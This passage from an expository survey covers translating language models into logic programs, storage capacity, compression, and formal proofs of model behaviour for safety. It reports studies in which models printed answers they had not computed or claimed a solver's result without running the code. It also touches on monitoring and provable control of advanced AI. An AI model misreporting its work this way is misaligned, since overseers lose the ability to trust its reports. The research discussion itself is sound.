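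The method also differs from the decompilation of small transformers, in which each line of the program comes from a known part of the network. Dávila Quintero's aim is a program that is correct about the world, whatever the network does. If the model has learned something false, a faithful translation has to include it, while Dávila Quintero would want to leave it out. A model's answer also depends on the question. The model that had learned to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would give a different answer when asked about the tower than when asked about Rome, so the stored program would depend on which question was asked.

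### Programs that reason with probabilities

A written program can also handle uncertainty. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand and colleagues propose having a language model translate each sentence into part of a program that describes how the world might have produced what people observe. A separate engine then calculates what probably follows. The proposal builds on the probabilistic language of thought, an idea from cognitive science that people think with something like small programs of this kind.

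One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament in which players differ in strength. The following version is much simpler and uses ProbLog, whereas Wong and colleagues used a language called Church. Each player is strong with probability 0.5, a strong player always beats a weak one, and a coin toss decides between equals:

```
0.5::strong(josh).
0.5::strong(lio).
0.5::toss.
beats(josh, lio) :- strong(josh), \+ strong(lio).
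beats(josh, lio) :- strong(josh), strong(lio), toss.
beats(josh, lio) :- \+ strong(josh), \+ strong(lio), toss.
evidence(beats(josh, lio)).
query(strong(josh)).
```

The last two lines translate "Josh beat Lio. Is Josh strong?" There are four combinations of strengths, each with probability 0.25. Josh always wins if only he is strong, wins half the time if both or neither are strong, and never wins if only Lio is strong. The probability that Josh wins is therefore 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5, and the probability that he is strong and wins is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so the answer is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. If the user adds that Lio is weak, the model writes one more line of evidence and the answer falls to about 0.67, because beating a weak player is weaker evidence that Josh is strong.

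The engine's arithmetic is exact, but it starts from numbers that a person or the language model assumed. The result of 0.75 is therefore not the language model's own degree of belief that Josh is strong, which still has to be measured from its hidden states.

### What a correct program leaves out

A checked program can establish that an answer is right without showing how the model arrived at it. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They gave three models scheduling, planning and logic problems and told them to write a program that finds the answer. They then examined 2,000 programs and the reasoning the models had written beforehand.

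In 85 per cent of cases, the model had already started to solve the problem in its reasoning, often reaching a complete answer. Most programs then searched for the answer again from scratch. When the reasoning and a program of this kind both produced an answer, the answers matched 88 per cent of the time. A reader of the program would see a systematic search, although the model had first found the answer by trying possibilities in prose.

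About 9 per cent of the programs that ran copied something from the model's answer. Forty-seven printed an answer they hadn't computed. These programs passed the usual tests when the model's answer was right, but they were always wrong when it was wrong, whereas 32 per cent of the independent programs corrected the mistake. Amonkar and colleagues then hid the problem's values from the model and supplied them only when the program ran, which removed 97 per cent of the premature solving without lowering accuracy.

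The remedy makes the program better at solving problems, but the program still isn't a record of the model's thinking. The model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record either. Amonkar and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models' written reasoning omitted cues that had influenced their answers. In legal tests, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models sometimes said an answer came from the solver when they hadn't run the code, which gave a different result when it was run. A developer can prevent this by running the solver outside the model and taking the answer directly from the solver's output.

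For mathematics, timetables and tax calculations, the user needs a right answer, and can check the translation and the result without knowing what led the model to them. Having the model write the program is therefore the better choice for these tasks, and it probably would have been for Dhanraj and Eliasmith's arithmetic too.

The difference matters when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a bank asks a model to assess a loan application. The model refuses the application and writes a program that refuses every applicant who earns less than €30,000. An engine can confirm that the refusal follows from the rule and the applicant's income, but not whether the model chose €30,000 because this applicant earns €29,000 and has a foreign name. If the bank instead fixes the rule in advance and has the program decide every case, the program contains the reason for each decision. The bank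 can then test the rule for unfair effects without knowing why the model wrote it.

Investigators who want to know whether a model suspected a test, followed a hidden instruction or ignored a warning can't rely on a logic program the model writes. A model that misrepresents its input in an ordinary answer could also misrepresent it in Prolog. The propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt were useful because they decoded propositions that remained accurate even when the model's output was inaccurate.

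The two methods could also be combined by using decoded hidden states to check the written translation. If a probe finds that the model represents Max as the designer, but the program encodes that he adores the design, a monitor can flag the line for a person to read. Kim and colleagues suggest studying models' internal mechanisms for this purpose. They point out, however, that translation into Lean currently takes very large models, and that nobody knows whether smaller models that are easier to interpret can do it well enough.

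## How compact could a translation be, and what could be proved from it?

A smaller language can make a translation longer. For example, an engineer can build any digital circuit from a single operation, NAND, which returns "false" only if both of its inputs are true. But "exactly one of A and B is true" takes four NANDs, so a design that uses this condition 1,000 times contains 4,000 NANDs. If the engineer adds the condition to the language as a new operation, defined once using four NANDs, the design shrinks to 1,000 operations.

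### Counting the whole length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, puts both costs into one sum. For a translation, the sum has three terms:

total length = language + statements + corrections

The language term counts the bits that define the symbols and rules. The statements describe the model in that language. The corrections list the cases that the statements get wrong, and without them the shortest translation would be empty.

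Suppose a model can form the past tense of 10,000 English verbs (the numbers here are invented). At 5 bits per letter and eight letters per verb, a plain list of the answers takes 400,000 bits. The rule "add -ed" might take 1,000 bits, including the definition of the language it is written in. If the rule fails for 200 verbs, each needs a correction of 54 bits, 14 to identify the verb and 40 to spell its past tense. The rule and corrections together take 11,800 bits, about 3 per cent of the list. Adding a 300-bit rule for "sing, sang" and "ring, rang" shortens the total only if it replaces at least six corrections. A faithful translation also reproduces the model's mistakes, so if the model outputs "goed", the translation needs one fewer correction.

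*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders by treating the active features as a message from which a receiver rebuilds the hidden state. Researchers usually prefer descriptions with few active features, but the paper finds cases where these aren't the shortest. In the extreme case, a list of features with a separate one for every hidden state needs only one active feature per state, but the list is as long as the data.

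The length also depends on what someone wants to translate. A hidden state of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each takes 80,000 bits, but a useful statement about it, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), takes a few dozen bits. Translating everything the model has learned means translating its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that include its weights.

### How much do models store?

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge language models can store in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer were drawn at random from lists of known length. A city from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person, apart from the name, come to about 48 bits. GPT-2-style models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so 100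 million parameters would hold roughly four million people. With only 100 presentations of each fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models trained on random tokens. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions can compress a sequence to 104 bits, the model must hold the other 600. The researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, adding sequences until the total number of bits held stopped growing. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits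 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space stored nothing. They regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights.

Later measurements depend just as much on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), the LoRA matrices added to Qwen2.5-1.5B held at least 2.00 bits per parameter.

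At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters holds 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes.

| Measurement | Material | Bits per parameter | For 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 9 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Biographies | 2 | 5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Biographies | 1 | 2.5 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 2 GB |

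At 16 bits per parameter, the model's file takes up 40 gigabytes. If the model were full of facts, at 2 bits per parameter, even a perfect translation would be about an eighth of that size. At 50 bits per statement, it would contain 800 million statements, compared with about 30 million in Cyc. A computer could search them easily, but a person reading one statement per second would need 25 years to read them all. A real model probably stores fewer facts than this, because most of its training text repeats itself or contains little information, and some of its parameters are used for grammar and reasoning.

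Average prediction quality doesn't reliably show whether a translation has kept the facts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on biographies, using weights that could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, such a model had 9 per cent of the storage capacity of a 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was only about 1.6 times as high. The model had stored more earlier in training and then suddenly lost it. All of the sudden loss came from the birth month, which the model had never learned to predict and now predicted worse than chance. A different training schedule raised capacity 2.7 times, so the number of bits stored per parameter also depends on how training ends.

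### Why facts resist compression

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. So whatever the language, fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description. A list of randomly chosen birthdays, for example, almost certainly has no such description.

A procedure follows a pattern, so a short description can capture it. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of 11 bits each, or about 1.4 megabytes. The addition method that children learn at school fits into a few lines and also works for longer numbers. Similarly, 16 million lines of D-RASP could shrink to three because the network was counting letters rather than storing facts about them.

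In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for the same difference in real models with 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts such as the year in which a museum opened. If any year from 1500 to 2025 is possible, the answer takes about 9 bits to store, however good the model is at reasoning. Other researchers had estimated that general ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge had kept pace, the share of correct answers at a given size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points per month. Among 100 open models, it rose by 0.13 points per month, which Li couldn't distinguish from zero. Li had dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed, which biases the results towards a link between score and size but doesn't easily explain why newer models of the same size did no better.

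If the program already has a reference database, the translation can be shorter. It then needs only about one bit per entry to record whether the model contains the fact, plus a full encoding of every fact that the model has wrong. The translation is shorter because the database stores the facts, not because they have been compressed.

### Is the rest noise?

A translator might write down every rule and fact it can find and still need gigabytes of corrections. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about what such a remainder would mean, often using the past tense as an example.

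Eliminativism is the view that neural networks make it possible to drop symbols from theories of thinking. McCoy and colleagues quote the psychologist James McClelland and his co-authors, who call symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". On this view, the past-tense rule "add -ed" is a rough summary of thousands of learned associations. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) argues that deep networks work this way and have no principled mapping to symbols.

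An eliminativist should expect the corrections to stay long and to follow patterns that the symbols don't capture. For example, a network might produce "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", because "spling" resembles "sing" and "ring". A rule with a list of exceptions would produce "splinged". Plain symbols don't represent similarity. As the 2021 paper points out, nothing about the symbols "Tuesday" and "Thursday" makes them alike.

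Implementationalism holds that a network can only behave like a symbol system by being one. As *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998) summarizes their argument, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that networks either implement classical models of thought or can't model thought at all. On this view, a network runs a symbol system as a chip runs a program. Whatever the right symbols leave out should therefore be noise, and removing it should leave the network's behaviour unchanged or improve it. But *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that people use the view to dismiss evidence from neural networks without making tangible predictions. Unless they name the symbols in advance, they can always say that nobody has found the right ones yet.

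Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, took an intermediate position, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism. A network satisfies many soft constraints at once, which are numerical preferences that can outweigh one another. The result can look like a hard rule, much as a gas follows simple laws although its molecules move in all directions. The symbolic description is an approximation that becomes exact only in a limit.

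McCoy and colleagues favour this view because their symbolic edits to GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed. If the view is right, the remainder should shrink without disappearing, but they leave open whether this would come from more training, a larger network, higher numerical precision or less noise, so the prediction is still hard to test. They say the remainder could be only noise, but think it may let networks combine exact structure with the vaguer, statistical side of language.

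Some evidence comes from replacing a model's hidden states and measuring how well it still performs. GPT-OSS lost little accuracy on tasks with exact answers when it ran on symbolic versions of its hidden states. But GPT-4 became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text when it ran on states rebuilt from a list of features, so the rebuilt states lacked information that GPT-4 uses to predict text. Some of that information may have been concepts that a better list would include, and an implementationalist would accept this too.

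The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, in a commentary published with Smolensky's article, doubted that an exact and complete description exists at any level, and thought it more important to ask which level gives useful generalizations. An engineer who wants to know the pressure in a tank is better off with the gas law than with a list of molecules, even though the law is less exact. An inexact translation can be useful in the same way, but anyone writing a program that relies on it needs to know how large the error is.

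### Judgements that may have no shorter description

Smolensky thought that symbols suit the knowledge that people pass on as explicit rules, as in science and law. Many people can read such rules and check each other's conclusions, and a beginner can apply them. He thought intuition could be described completely and precisely only at the level of the numbers. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), even John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI based on logic, thought it worth exploring whether symbols might be insufficient where intuition is important.

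Suppose the judgement that an email is sarcastic depends on 1,000 small cues. If each cue has an 8-bit weight, the weights take 8,000 bits. Giving every pair of cues its own weight adds 499,500 more weights and brings the total to about 4 million bits. A formal language can express this weighted sum exactly, but the translation is then just the same weights in a different notation. Replacing the weights with a few if-then rules makes the translation shorter but less accurate.

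A large number of weights may still follow a simple pattern. If the pair weights all depend on ten underlying factors, such as politeness, about 10,000 numbers can replace the 499,500. No general calculation can determine whether a shorter description exists, because, as Morris and colleagues note, the length of the shortest possible description is uncomputable. Failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that there is none, so the objection remains a conjecture about what networks learn.

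A program could let the network judge things like whether an email is sarcastic. The program would receive sarcastic(email12) with a probability of 0.8 and reason exactly from there. The translation would be compact because it left the network's computation untranslated, but nobody could prove anything that depended on that computation.

### From a theorem to a claim about the model

Suppose a programmer proves that a logic program never approves a request to delete a patient's records. If the program is a translation of a language model, the claim about the model is weaker:

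model's error rate ≤ program's error rate + share of requests on which the two differ

The program's error rate is zero, but if the model differs from the program on at most 0.1 per cent of requests, the model may wrongly approve up to 1,000 in a million.

A test can only estimate this share. If it finds no difference on 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the share is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this bound applies only to requests of the same kind as those in the test, and an attacker can search for requests on which the program and the model differ.

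To guarantee the model's choice on every input, we need a proven limit on how far its scores can differ from the program's. Suppose the program scores "refuse" 5 points higher than "approve", and each of the model's scores is proven to be within 2 points of the program's. In the worst case, the model scores "refuse" 2 points lower than the program does and "approve" 2 points higher. "Refuse" still leads by 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 point, so the model also refuses. If the limit were 3 points, "approve" could lead by 1 point, so the proof would not guarantee a refusal.

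### Compact proofs for small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The explanation is that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

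There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Trying them all gives the exact accuracy, but takes a lot of computing and uses no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip cases, with worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Operations (rough) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
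| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a property that the researchers proved for networks of this design. If the network gives the right answer for simpler inputs such as (7, 40, 7, 9) and (12, 40, 12, 9), it also gives the right answer for (7, 40, 12, 9). The third proof saves more work but relies on worst-case assumptions more often.

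The strength of a guarantee depends heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. If two parts of the network depend on the same input number and the proof treats them separately, it may combine a worst case where that number is 3 with one where it is 60, which can't happen. A technique that reduces this mismatch raised the third guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent with a proof of about the same length. Some other variants of similar length guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent, which is correct but too low to be useful.

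Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. One can therefore grade an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how good the guarantee is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this for networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five objects, and found that its fuller explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

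### Errors without structure

The main obstacle is the part of a network that looks like noise. The attention scores in these transformers are the product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Reducing the product to this pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

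Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the usual bound, in which K is the most that a layer can amplify a difference:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after 20 layers is 0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1), or more than 10,000. The real error may be tiny, because most errors point in directions that the layers don't amplify and many cancel out. A proof can use this only if someone can explain why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. They suggest accepting arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case, which would mean giving up a guarantee that holds for every input.

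In the dispute about symbols, implementationalists would expect the remainder to be harmless noise. Even if they are right, a proof can't ignore the remainder without a reason why it stays harmless.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand by showing how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for many layers. Errors arise where several features affect the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of a neuron's input on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80 per cent but made the reconstruction 20 per cent worse. The resulting proofs give useful guarantees for a single MLP layer, but their guarantees for the whole model are still vacuous.

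Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) aim for a narrower guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithms search for a circuit, a small part of a network, and prove that it agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is stronger than a test on examples, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that region.

### The case for safety by proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is far more capable than people. Even such an AI cannot make a false theorem true, and a simple program can check a proof that no human could find or understand. They expected AI to supply the proofs, and they also wanted it to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. The computer-checked mathematics of 2026 strongly supports their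 expectation that AI can supply proofs. The evidence that AI can rewrite networks as code is much weaker. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, wrote Python for only about half of its small tasks.

If the extracted code ran instead of the network, there would be no need to bound the error between the two, because the theorem would be about the system in use. But that system would lack whatever the translation had missed. If that includes intuitive judgement, the verified program would be safer but less capable than the network.

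In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to prove that an AI meets a safety specification without requiring anyone to translate its network. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which must prove that the AI meets the specification. The proof may also show that the probability of harm stays below some limit. They argue that tests can never cover every situation a powerful system will meet, and that engineers in fields such as aviation already demand quantitative evidence of safety.

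Critics reply that such a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, as well as accurate data about the people who might be exposed. He doesn't expect AI to overcome this soon, because better reasoning can't replace missing measurements. There is also no formal definition of "harm" that covers everything people care about, and a system that satisfies a flawed definition may still do damage.

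Supporters answer that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, for example by treating every unfamiliar DNA sequence as dangerous. The system would then refuse many harmless requests, and the proof would still depend on recognizing familiar sequences correctly. The case for proof is stronger when the property to be proved is formal, such as that a program checks every outgoing command against a list of permitted commands. Proving this requires no model of the human body and no translation of the network that issues the commands.
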